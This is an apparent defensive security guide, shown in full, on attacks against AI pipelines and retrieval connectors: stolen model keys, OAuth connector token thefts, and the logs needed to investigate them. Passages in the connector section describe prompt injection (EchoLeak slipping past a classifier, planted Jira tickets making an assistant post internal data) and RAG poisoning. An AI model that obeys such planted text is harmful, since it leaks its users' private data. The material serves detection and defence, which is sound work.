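All three attacks probably began with a flaw, but the attackers then relied on living off the land to different degrees. In the Kestra case, they needed the flaw only to get past the login. They then created a workflow, which is what the product is for, and used it to read secrets from other containers on the same machine. An intruder with a stolen Kestra password could have done the same without exploiting a flaw. The attackers also used Kestra's data store to hold some of what they collected, which left fewer files for an investigator to find.

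In the RAGFlow case, the added code captured keys when an administrator saved them. If someone cleaning up after the break-in had replaced the stolen keys before removing that code, the attackers would have got the new ones too. An early sign came several days before the attackers ran any code, when the server fetched an outside address that someone had supplied to test whether it would respond.

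Microsoft published searches that its customers can run to look for similar activity. One looks for a gateway or workflow server that starts a command shell, a downloader or Python with a command that mentions secrets or databases. The condition about secrets or databases matters for Kestra because workflow servers routinely start shells in normal use. A gateway forwards requests, so it has little reason to start one.

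These searches partly address Hawkins and Thompson's complaint in January 2025 that there were no good public rules for detecting misuse of machine-learning platforms. Rules now exist for some attacks on gateways and workflow servers. But they examine the programs that start on a server, so they would miss an intruder who exports a model from Vertex AI with a valid token, which doesn't start any of those programs. It is unclear how far public rules for that kind of theft have improved, and a company would be wise to assume it has to write its own.

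Attacks on these systems are not rare. Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reports that one piece of cryptomining malware mostly infected servers running AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machines.

### The platform breaches of autumn 2026

Many developers also leave model keys with outside companies that host their applications, run models or provide coding agents. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine such companies that disclosed security incidents in October 2026: Fireworks AI, Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. Read and McCarthy later added NVIDIA's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) adds WorkOS.

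The companies gave different causes. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning blamed stolen credentials. Railway suspected that the intruder had gained extra rights in its build system, Warp pointed to a supplier, and OpenCode pointed to an old system. Three companies saw signs that groups of AI agents had carried out the attacks. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw connecting the incidents, but in all the public accounts the intruders searched for customers' stored environment variables, especially those containing keys to AI models. One group could have been responsible for all the incidents, or several groups could have noticed the same opportunity. Zeabur is closing down because of its breach.

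Stolen model keys are valuable because they are easy to sell. Read and McCarthy describe brokers who trade in access to models, so a thief doesn't need to have a use for the models. OpenCode and CommandCode blamed their breaches on attempts at distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation requires an enormous number of answers, and someone using a stolen key doesn't have to pay for them.

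### How thieves use a stolen key

Google and others call this kind of theft "LLMjacking". It can be a pure living-off-the-land attack, because a thief who has the key needs no malware and sends ordinary requests to the provider's standard interface.

Read and McCarthy traced the use of two corporate keys that thieves obtained through one of the breached platforms. The keys gave access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from many companies. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each key with a single request from a home internet address. The request first asked for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then succeeded with the cheaper Opus 5.5. For the next few days, the same small program made between 14 and 120 requests a day with each key, apparently to confirm that the keys still worked.

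On the fourth day, the thieves tried one key on a long list of models and checked its usage limits. They then made about 800,000 requests over thirty hours, more than seven a second, and about 90% succeeded. The key's settings let them spread the load over Amazon's data centres around the world, so the service slowed or refused only about 6% of the requests. The requests stopped when somebody disabled the key.

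The owner could have stopped the theft before most of the cost arose. Most earlier requests with the key had come from the platform's own servers, so even the thief's first request, from a home IP address, was unusual. During the quiet days, though, there were far too few requests to set off a spending alarm.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for model credentials and puts some victims' losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. These worst cases are a poor guide to what a typical victim pays, but they show that a monthly review of the bill is too slow, because a stolen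 model key can become very expensive within hours, whereas a hidden miner uses up computing power gradually.

Attackers most often got in with a stolen or exposed cloud credential. Google also includes less serious cases, in which people persuade a company's customer-support chatbot to do unrelated work, such as writing code. Quillmere's assistant could be misused this way too. This would cost Quillmere far less than a stolen key, and the requests would arrive through the same chat window that hotel staff use.

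### Traces in orchestration and training systems

In most of these cases a reviewer has to compare records from two systems, such as the scheduler's log and the bill, because the intruder may control one of them.

| Trace | Ordinary work | Possible misuse | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | An engineer's account or the weekly schedule | A job from an outside address, or from an account that doesn't normally submit jobs | A shared token doesn't identify a person, and a stolen password produces the right name |
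| Image | A container image that the company built | An unfamiliar image, or a job that downloads further programs after it starts | Malicious commands can run inside an approved image |
| Job lifetime | Tests that take minutes and training runs that take hours | Very short jobs that contact an outside address; a job that keeps a connection open for most of a day | Experiments vary widely, and an intruder with a login key no longer needs jobs |
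| Credential requests | A job asks for access to its own data | A job reads other containers' secrets or requests tokens for unrelated services | Reading a secret from the job's own environment variables may leave no entry |
| Processor use against billing | Billed hours roughly match the hours of known jobs | A machine stays on with no job to explain it; GPU memory is full while reported use is zero | An intruder can falsify the machine's readings, and a fixed monthly price hides mining |
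| Model copies | The release step fetches the approved version | Someone exports many models, or a stored model file changes without a new version in the registry | The storage log may not record reads or changes of individual files unless the company has turned this on |
| Requests to paid models | Steady use from the company's or a supplier's servers | A single test request from a new address, followed days later by a flood | The first requests cost almost nothing, and a change of supplier also brings new addresses |

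## Misuse of retrieval connectors

A stolen model key lets a thief run up the victim's bill, but a stolen token for a retrieval connector can do more damage because it gives access to the mail, tickets and shared files that the model reads. The thief can read these without using the assistant. Someone with access to the assistant can ask it for secrets, and an outsider without access can plant text for it to find and follow. Criminals have stolen connector tokens on a large scale, while the best-known cases of planted text are researchers' demonstrations.

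### How a connector finds a passage

A connector either copies a source in advance or searches it when someone asks a question. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* calls these synced and federated access. A synced connector typically works in five steps:

1. On a schedule, the connector signs in to the source and reads every file its credentials can open.
2. Software splits the text into short passages.
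3. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, and an index stores them alongside the text.
4. When someone asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector, and the index returns the passages with the closest vectors.
5. The assistant adds those passages to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer.

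A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An assistant that always takes the five highest-scoring passages will do so even when only three are relevant to the question. The score also does not depend on who wrote a passage or who may read it.

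A synced connector copies everything from the source on a schedule, while a federated connector searches the source each time someone asks a question. The source's log therefore has an entry for every federated search. If the connector is synced, the log has only the scheduled reads, and nothing is added when someone asks a question.

### Whose permissions apply

Many connectors act on behalf of the user, who signs in to the source and approves the connection. The connector receives a token that represents the user, and the source then applies that user's permissions. For example, according to OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can't use files that the connected Google account can't open.

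Other connectors use one broad service account for everyone. This is convenient because an administrator signs in only once, and a shared index needs an account that can read everything in it. But every request then reaches the source under the same account, so the source can't apply different permissions to different users.

Suppose only two people at Quillmere may open the payroll file, and the storage service blocks anyone else who tries. The assistant's file connector can read every folder, so someone without access to the file could ask the assistant what the engineers earn and get an answer.

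*Unexpected behavior in Snowflake's Cortex AI*, by the data-security company Cyera, describes a similar effect in Cortex Search, a service for searching data held in Snowflake. Cyera reports that the service runs with the rights of the role that owns the index, so a user who is allowed to call it can read indexed data from a table they can't query directly, including values that Snowflake would normally mask. Nudge Security, another vendor, reports that Snowflake has acknowledged the issue and is working on fixes.

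A company can keep the connector's broad account and still restrict results to what the person asking may open. Microsoft's *Understand access controls and data security* explains that a Copilot connector can copy each item along with its access control list, which names who may open it. The search software can then use these lists to filter the results when someone asks a question. Microsoft's Azure AI Search takes a token for the user, looks up the user's groups and builds a filter from them.

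This permission-aware retrieval can fail in several ways. An administrator can set a Copilot connector to "Visible to everyone", which opens its contents to the whole organisation. Microsoft warns that this may expose sensitive files, and an administrator who picks the wrong setting has to delete the connection and create it again. A synced index may also be out of date, so if Quillmere closes a folder to most staff on Monday morning, the assistant may keep quoting from it until the next synchronisation. Azure AI Search also supports only 1,000 permission entries for each file in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and Microsoft says it may not enforce any beyond that.

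In May 2026, Microsoft tested how Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handled SharePoint files under various restrictions. None of them could read a file that the user had no permission to open. When a user had permission for the file but a separate restriction on the site excluded them, Claude reported that it had found the file and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata, while the other three gave no access. Microsoft sells Copilot and chose the tests, so the comparison is a poor basis for ranking the products, but it does show that a connector can reveal something about a file without opening it.

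### Stolen connector tokens

The largest known theft through an AI product's connectors involved Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift's owner, Salesloft, connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets an application read someone's account without knowing the password. In August 2025, a thief used Drift's OAuth tokens to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts.

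The intrusion began in a Salesloft GitHub account. The Record reports that the intruder had access to the account from March to June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder later got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft didn't explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account or moved from there to AWS.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, dates the thefts from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. The thief exported large amounts of data and then searched it for AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens, which could lead to further victims. The thief did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

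One victim, the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline:

| Date in August 2025 | What the thief did in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
|---|---|
| 12th | Signed in with the connector's credential and listed the types of record |
| 13th | Examined the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them |
| 14th | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, and checked the limits on requests |
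| 16th | Counted the support cases |
| 17th | Switched to a different server, exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job 24 seconds later |

Deleting the job removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. It found that the stolen text contained 104 of its own access tokens, most likely because customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests. Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no suspicious use.

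Cloudflare hadn't noticed the theft. Salesloft announced a security issue in Drift on 20 August and, with Salesforce, cancelled the tokens. In its notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two products but didn't mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft on 23 August, six days after the export. On 28 August, Google widened its warning to every token stored in Drift, because the thief had also read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The stolen tokens included ones for Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

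The Drift thefts closely fit the definition of a living-off-the-land attack because the thief read Salesforce through its standard interface, with credentials that customers had approved. In hindsight, the content and origin of the activity showed that it was misuse. As in the Snowflake thefts, the thief had to explore first, counting every user and studying how support staff hand over cases, which a chatbot's connector has little reason to do. Cloudflare published the server addresses and the names the thief's programs used so that other customers could search their own logs.

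Similar thefts followed. In November 2025, attackers abused applications from Gainsight, another company whose products connect to Salesforce (Microsoft, 2026). The next large case was Klue, a market-intelligence platform that holds the same kind of tokens for its customers' sources, though it isn't primarily an AI assistant. According to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, an extortion group calling itself Icarus entered Klue's systems in June 2026 with a compromised service-account credential. The group stole tokens for customers' connections and used them to copy Salesforce data in bulk. Klue's connections also covered SharePoint, Google Drive and Slack. More than a dozen organisations confirmed that they were affected, including the security companies Huntress, BeyondTrust and Recorded Future.

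McCabe and Feminella (2026) found in *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* that the attacker's scripts read records for almost 24 hours. In at least one victim's account, the attacker sent nearly a thousand queries within 15 minutes. McCabe and Feminella attribute the lack of alarms to companies watching integration accounts much less closely than employees' accounts.

Klue reacted faster than Salesloft had. Datadog Security Labs dates the first unusual activity to 11 June. Klue noticed it on 12 June and cancelled its customers' OAuth credentials the next day (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). Extortion emails still began arriving on 16 June. When an export takes minutes or hours, even a response within two days only limits the damage.

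Thieves have also persuaded victims to create the token for them. Microsoft found that, in campaigns that began in mid-2025, callers posing as IT support talked employees into approving a malicious application disguised as Data Loader, a legitimate Salesforce tool. The log would show an employee granting access to an application, as it would at the start of a genuine connection.

A connector token can give attackers access to more than documents. In the first months of 2026, attackers compromised Context.ai, an AI tool that an employee of the hosting company Vercel had connected to a work account. Trend Micro traces the case to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February. The attackers used Context.ai's tokens to enter Vercel's systems and reach environment variables belonging to some customers' projects. Paganini (2026), in *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal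 environments accessed*, reports that Vercel classed these variables as non-sensitive. After the initial malware infection, the attackers depended on access that the employee had granted.

Microsoft now offers customers alerts for a Salesforce application that appears at a new network address, reads a new type of record or calls a new function. These alerts would suit the Drift and Klue cases well, but would be less useful against a thief who works from the vendor's own servers and reads the records the connector normally reads.

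### Asking the assistant for secrets

Anyone who can use the assistant, such as a curious employee or an intruder with an employee's password, can misuse the connector without having its token. The blog post *Why Copilot Without Security Trimming Is Just a Very Polite Insider Threat* gives examples of what such a person might type, including a question about salary bands and a request to list ongoing investigations. Copilot will use any matching file that the user can technically open, even if someone shared it by mistake.

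Without an assistant, employees often don't know that a file has been shared too widely. An assistant can find the file from a description of its contents. This helps intruders even more than employees, because it spares them the exploring that left clear traces in Snowflake and Salesforce. An intruder at Quillmere could ask whether any hotel had ever sent a password in a support ticket. Such a search would often succeed, judging by the 104 tokens in Cloudflare's support cases.

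Companies can try to keep assistants away from certain files that the user is allowed to open. Microsoft tested a file that contained sensitive information, under a policy meant to stop Copilot from processing it. Copilot did not process the file, but the connectors for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude read it. The policy was written for Copilot, so a company that relies on such a policy should check whether it applies to every assistant its staff have connected.

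The best evidence of how someone used a retrieval connector is the question they asked. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that Copilot's prompts, responses and citations form an activity history that administrators can search. The data source's own log is less informative, and if the connector uses a broad service account, that log may not even name the person who asked. But a reviewer can't tell misuse from authorised work by the question alone. A manager about to hire an engineer has a good reason to ask about salary bands, and an intruder using that manager's account could type the same words. The reviewer has to find out whether the manager was hiring and, if so, whether it was the manager who asked.

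The evidence for misuse through questions to an assistant consists mainly of product tests and invented examples. The thefts from Drift's and Klue's customers did not depend on such questions. This misuse may still be common because, like tampering with training data, it brings no ransom demand to alert the company.

### Planted text that the assistant obeys

To carry out prompt injection through a retrieval connector, an attacker only has to get text into something the assistant may later search, such as an inbox or a ticket queue. In a build system, prompt injection usually reaches an agent through a bug report or a proposed change.

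EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could send an employee one specially written email and make Copilot reveal information it had gathered for the employee. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past both a classifier meant to recognise prompt injection and a safeguard that removed suspicious links.

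Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Its official severity score was 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* found no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously, so EchoLeak is known only as a demonstration against a widely used product.

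In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, places EchoLeak in a family of attacks that had already affected about a dozen products. These attacks require an assistant that can read private data, is exposed to text from outsiders, and can send data out. In the usual version, the model puts the private data into the address of a link, and clicking the link sends the data to the attacker's server. Removing any of the three conditions prevents the theft, but an assistant that never reads outsiders' text is of little use for answering mail.

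The security vendor Cato Networks demonstrated an attack in which the way out was a support ticket. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, used Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for handling support requests. MCP is a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. The demonstration went as follows:

1. An outsider submitted a ticket that contained instructions for an AI model.
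2. A support engineer used an assistant connected to Atlassian's MCP server to process the ticket.
3. The assistant followed the instructions and fetched internal data with the engineer's permissions.
4. It wrote the data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

The outsider never signed in to the internal system, and no data went to an unfamiliar server. The ticket's history would probably show a reply from the engineer's account, as it would for any other ticket. The reply's contents and the searches before it would be different.

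Waizel and colleagues also noted that a web search turns up many companies' support portals. A portal is at risk only if someone handling its requests uses an assistant that can both read internal data and write replies, so the search doesn't show how many portals are vulnerable.

Giving a connector the asking user's permissions wouldn't have stopped either attack. The engineer was entitled to read the internal data, and the attacker relied on that. Those permissions still limit what an attacker can reach. If the engineer's assistant had used an account that could read every project, the ticket could have exposed all of them.

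Attackers can also plant text to make a system give a wrong answer rather than to steal data. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early experiment. The researchers chose questions and a false answer to each, then added five texts per question to databases of millions of texts. Part of each planted text resembled the question, so that the search would select it, and the rest supported the false answer. The systems gave the false answer about 90% of the time. The set-up favoured the attacker, who knew the questions in advance and could fill all five of the passages that the systems retrieved by default.

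Later work suggests that such results don't fully carry over to other settings. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. The attacks worked well on standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions, and the defences didn't protect reliably. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

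These studies are over a year old, so their percentages may not apply to the assistants now on sale. The finding about adaptive attackers will probably hold for longer, and EchoLeak is an example from a real product. A defence that stops a fixed list of known attacks may do little against someone who keeps rewriting the text until it works.

### A refund question that also reads a payroll file

At 10:14 one Tuesday, a hotel receptionist asks Quillmere's assistant when a guest will get a refund for a cancelled booking. The assistant correctly replies that refunds take five working days. But the log of the company's file store shows that the file connector opened the November payroll file in the same minute.

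The assistant may have retrieved the payroll file for an ordinary reason. It takes the five best matches for each question. The refund policy supplied three passages and an old ticket supplied the fourth. The fifth came from the payroll file, which has a column headed "expense refunds", because nothing else in the company's files matched better. The model didn't use that passage because it didn't help to answer the question.

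The old ticket might instead contain planted instructions to look for salaries. Or the payroll entry might have nothing to do with the receptionist, because a thief with a copy of the connector's token happened to be reading files at the time. Quillmere's connector searches the file store live, so the records would compare like this:

| Record | Chance match | Planted instructions | Stolen token |
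|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval log, kept by the assistant's software | One search, using the receptionist's words; payroll passage ranked fifth | A second search, for salaries, after the assistant has read the ticket | The refund search, but no entry for the payroll file |
| File store's log | Connector opens the payroll file from the assistant's server | The same | Connector opens the payroll file, perhaps from an unfamiliar address and along with many other files |
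| Answer | Refund times only | Refund times, possibly with salary details or an odd link | Refund times only |

A reviewer can tell a chance match from planted instructions using the retrieval log, if it records the search terms and the order of events. The file store's log isn't enough, because it shows the assistant opening the file in both cases. To find a stolen token, the reviewer has to compare the two logs and look for a file that the connector opened without a matching search.

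With a synced connector, that comparison would raise false alarms every night, because the connector reads the payroll file whenever it updates the index. A reviewer would need the synchronisation schedule and would have to ask about any reads outside it. The file store would also have no entry for the receptionist's question, so only the retrieval log would show that the assistant had used the payroll passage.

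The model's answer is the weakest of the three records because it can look normal in every case. Some products add a list of sources to the answer. VentureBeat reports that ChatGPT's company-knowledge feature, for example, shows the sources it used and the snippets it took from them. Such a list is more trustworthy when the retrieval software produces it, because planted instructions could make the model omit a source from a list it writes itself.

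Quillmere can treat the assistant's reading of the payroll file as innocent if the search terms came from the receptionist's question, the payroll passage arrived in the same batch as the others, and the assistant then made no further searches or outside requests. Even without an attack, the connector's settings were a problem because they let the assistant read the payroll file, although nobody at Quillmere had authorised it to use staff salaries when answering hotels. If the question had been slightly different, the model might have quoted them.

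Connectors can also behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the files. AldiPower (2026), a user of OpenAI's developer forum, had two connectors to the same server enabled in one ChatGPT conversation and reported that ChatGPT began an action through one and continued it through the other, carrying over a one-time confirmation code without telling the user. The server treated the connectors as separate clients, so its log could have looked as if someone had intercepted the code. This is one person's account, but reviewers should rule out this cause before assuming a theft.

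A connector that starts using a new function may have been misused, or its maker may have updated it. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, writes that a third of the connectors for Claude and ChatGPT changed their permissions within six weeks. Even a match with a published list of attackers' addresses needs checking. Microsoft removed two addresses from its list for the Salesforce thefts after learning that they belonged to a researcher.

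## Recording what is authorised and keeping the evidence

A reviewer can't tell whether Quillmere's preparation job should have read 212,000 tickets one Sunday unless someone wrote down beforehand what the job was allowed to do. The company also needs logs of what the job did, stored where an intruder can't delete them. It has to arrange both before any alarm, starting with a list of everything that runs unattended.

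### Listing every job and connector

Teams tend to forget the jobs that never fail, so asking around produces an incomplete list. A better list begins with the systems that start jobs or issue credentials: the workflow files, the scheduler, the cloud provider's list of roles, the registered runners, and the settings pages where staff connect assistants to other services. The cloud bill can help find others, since a service that costs money is probably running. The list can then be checked for gaps against the nine stages in OpenSSF's guide. A list with nothing under continuous training, for example, is probably missing whatever starts the retraining.

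For each job or connector, the company then fills in the same seven facts. Three of Quillmere's entries might look like this:

| | Sunday preparation job | Release bot | File connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Marsh | Visser, one of the two engineers who approve releases | Nobody |
| Identity | `data-prep`, which the training and testing jobs also use | `release-bot` | `file-connector` |
| What starts it | The schedule, or any engineer by hand | An engineer's approval of a release | Any question to the assistant |
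| Data it may read | All tickets, including guests' names | The whole code repository | Every shared folder |
| Data it may write | Training storage | The whole code repository | None |
| Destinations it may contact | The ticket system and Quillmere's storage | The code-hosting service | The file store and the assistant's server |
| Who may change its definition | Anyone who can write to the code repository | Anyone who can write to the code repository | Two administrators |

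The table shows two problems. Nobody owns the file connector, so nobody would notice if its behaviour changed. The release bot can write to the repository that holds the preparation job's filter, so anyone who stole the bot's credential could change what the model learns.

The last row is the easiest to get wrong because a job's definition includes every script it calls. StepSecurity found that in the wfx campaign, the attacker sometimes pasted the secret-stealing code into ordinary shell scripts that the victim's workflows already ran. Anyone who can edit such a script can change what the job does without editing the workflow file.

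CISA and its partners recommend that companies define an automated account's normal behaviour by time of day, the machines it connects from and to, and the accounts it can affect. If a job's owner can't state those limits, they don't know the job well enough to judge an alert about it.

### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

Owners usually describe what a job does, which is less than what it could do. The entries for reading and writing should therefore come from the access rules themselves. A reviewer can then compare them with what the logs show the identity doing over a few months, and with what the owner says it needs:

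- If the identity has a permission that it neither uses nor needs, the company can probably remove it. Quillmere's release bot may write to every file in the repository, but in three months it changed only the one that holds the version number.
- If the identity uses a permission that its owner can't explain, someone should find out why. The cause may be a forgotten task or an intruder.
- If the owner says the identity needs a permission but the logs show no use of it, the task may be a rare one, such as a year-end report, or the logs may not cover it.

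Old settings are a common reason for excess permissions. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026), a practitioner's guide to securing GitHub Actions, explains that every workflow originally received a token that could read and write almost everything in its repository. GitHub made the default read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories, so a company has to check each of its older repositories.

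The comparison can mislead in two ways. If the storage log doesn't record reads of individual files, a permission to read them will look unused, and removing it will break the job. If an intruder was active during those months, the list of permissions in use will include those the intruder used, so a company that approves everything on the list may approve the access used for the theft.

### What an authorisation record contains

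The inventory describes what a job normally does, while an authorisation record shows that someone with the authority to do so approved a particular piece of work. To be usable, the record has to name the request, the approver, the code version, the time window and the expected effect, in enough detail for a reviewer to tell when an operation contradicts it.

If Quillmere wrote a new record every Sunday, the approver would soon stop reading them. A standing approval with an end date works better for a weekly job:

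| Field | Entry for the weekly retraining |
|---|---|
| Request | J. Marsh, 26 November 2026: retrain the support assistant on the past week's closed tickets, every Sunday until 28 February 2027 |
| Approver | R. Visser, 27 November, after signing in again with a phone |
| Code version | Commit `7c41e9`, which includes the filter, the label rule, the source list and the training settings |
| Time window | Preparation from 1 to 3 a.m.; training and tests from 3 a.m. to 1 p.m. |
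| Expected effect | Reads 3,500 to 5,000 tickets closed in the past seven days; writes one training file to Quillmere's storage; adds one model of about 14 GB to the registry, awaiting approval; sends nothing outside Quillmere's cloud account |
| Not covered | Release to customers, which needs its own approval on Monday |

The approval ends if any file in that commit changes or if anything happens outside the expected effect. An engineer who wants to reprocess the whole year files a separate request for 212,000 tickets that night. If the reviewer finds no such request, the read does not match the standing record, and the reviewer can ask Marsh about that specific mismatch.

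The record also helps catch the thief who copies the shared token from the training machine at 4 a.m. and uses it to read raw tickets. The reads come from the correct identity while the Sunday run is still under way, but the preparation job should have finished with the tickets by 3 a.m. A thief who copied only the cleaned training file would be harder to catch, because the training job is expected to read that file all morning.

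The approver must be a person, and not the one who made the request. Houwing notes that GitHub workflows could originally approve proposed changes, which satisfied a rule requiring approval. GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022, but workflows could still approve changes by default. At Quillmere, the second sign-in prevents a thief who has only Visser's password from approving their own request.

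For urgent repairs, Quillmere could let an engineer act first and file the record within a day, marked as late. A late record is weaker evidence because the person writing it already knows what the logs show, but it is much better than an unwritten agreement made over lunch.

These records don't help if the job can rewrite its own approval, so Quillmere should keep them in a separate cloud account that `data-prep`, `release-bot` and the engineers' everyday accounts can't write to. The approval system should be able to add records but not change them. CISA and its partners likewise recommend storing logs centrally, where entries can't be changed once written.

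### What the logs record and how long they last

The table below covers widely used products in each layer of a pipeline. The GitHub audit log entries apply to its Enterprise plan.

| Layer | Recorded by default | Needs switching on | Kept for | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository (GitHub audit log) | Changes to settings, access and apps; Git events such as pushes and clones | Requests to GitHub's API; copying to outside storage | 180 days, but seven days for Git events | Entries expire; owners of a self-hosted installation set the period |
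| CI/CD (GitHub Actions) | Run records, logs and artifacts | Longer retention | 90 days unless the company changes it | Anyone with write access to the repository |
| Cloud identity (AWS CloudTrail) | Management events, such as requests for a role | A lasting copy | 90 days | Nobody can alter the default history |
| Storage (AWS) | Creation of buckets and changes to their settings | Reads and writes of individual files, usually at extra cost | As long as the company chooses | Whoever administers the place where the logs go |
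| Cluster (Ray) | Past jobs and their output, on the dashboard | A copy outside the cluster | Depends on the installation | Anyone who controls the cluster |
| Model registry | Versions and their approval status | Storage logging for the model files | Depends on the product | Usually the registry's administrators |
| Retrieval (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Prompts, responses and citations | For a company's own assistant, search terms and the passages retrieved | Depends on the company's settings | Usually administrators |

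Until October 2026, GitHub kept the record of each workflow run for more than 400 days, even after the detailed log had expired. GitHub announced in *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (2026) that from 1 October the records would expire together with the logs. Private repositories can keep both for up to 400 days and public ones for up to 90, according to GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*. Extending the retention period affects only new records. The attackers who added a build configuration to a victim's TeamCity server went unnoticed for over a year. With GitHub's default settings, the run records from the first nine months of such an intrusion would have expired before anyone noticed it.

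An intruder can delete a record before it expires. GitHub's *Deleting a workflow run* states that write access to a repository is enough to delete a completed run, and the wfx attacker's stolen tokens had that access. Deleting only the log removes less evidence. When GitHub (2020) introduced that option, deleting a log left the list of jobs, steps and results in place.

Customers on the Enterprise plan have a second source of evidence, the audit log. According to GitHub (2021), it records when a workflow run is created, completed, deleted or rerun, and which secrets each job received. The list of secrets is particularly useful after a theft, because the company can use it to identify which ones to replace. But the entries for created runs, completed runs and prepared jobs are available only through the API, so administrators won't see them when they view the log in a browser.

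Companies on cheaper plans can use webhooks, messages that GitHub sends to a customer's server when a chosen event occurs. If Quillmere's server stores a message each time a run starts, that message remains even if an intruder deletes the run from GitHub.

Enterprise customers can also have GitHub continuously copy the audit log to their own storage. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* explains that the copy includes only events that occur after the customer turns it on. GitHub needs only write permission to send the log to Amazon's storage service, so someone who stole that credential couldn't use it to read the archive. The storage bucket should still keep old versions of each file, because write permission can also allow someone to overwrite files.

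The owner's account is the weak point, because an enterprise owner can pause or delete the stream at any time. GitHub saves events for seven days during a pause, but after three weeks it discards the backlog and restarts the stream from the present. Every pause should therefore require an authorisation record.

GitHub streams API requests only if a separate setting is turned on, and even then it includes only those it considers relevant to security. Companies may want these requests because they show which tokens a given application uses, according to GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025).

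The default cloud record has a different gap. According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, every account automatically gets an unalterable 90-day history for each region, but this history leaves out data events, such as the file reads that would have shown what the Qubole intruder took. To fill the gap, a company has to add each type of resource to a lasting log, which AWS warns can cost extra. Quillmere could begin with the buckets that hold tickets and models. CISA and its partners name Azure Activity Log and Google Cloud Audit Logs as the equivalents on the other large clouds. They also advise companies to set up logging even for cloud services they don't use, since an intruder may pick one because nobody is watching it.

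What clusters, registries and retrieval software log depends so much on the installation that a test is more reliable than the manual. Marsh could submit a harmless job that reads one specially named file, register a dummy model and ask the assistant a question containing an unusual word. If any of these doesn't appear in the logs the next morning, it isn't being recorded. The test is worth repeating after every upgrade, because updates can stop a log without anyone noticing.

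Even with all logging turned on, a company may not see what happened inside a runner. GitHub (2026) acknowledged in its March security roadmap that organisations often have "limited insight into what executed". It planned to release a public preview of a near-real-time feed of workflow activity within three to six months, and to add network records later.

Access to archived logs also needs to be restricted, because the logs can contain secrets. GitHub hides known secrets in workflow logs, but Houwing points out that code can get past the filter by printing a secret in another form. The Gheist attackers deliberately put secrets in the logs. Since November, GitHub (2026) has offered a preview of a service that searches finished logs for secrets. A company that copies its logs elsewhere before that search will also copy any secrets in them.

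### Joining the logs

Each log answers only part of the question. To connect an approval with what happened to the data, a reviewer needs values that appear in more than one log. Suppose Quillmere gives each Sunday job its own credential and has the scheduler pass a run number from job to job. The reviewer can then follow one run through five records:

1. The authorisation record names commit `7c41e9` and a start at 1 a.m. on Sunday.
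2. The scheduler's log shows that run 1842 started at 1 a.m. from that commit.
3. The cloud identity log shows that run 1842 received a temporary credential, and gives the credential's identifier.
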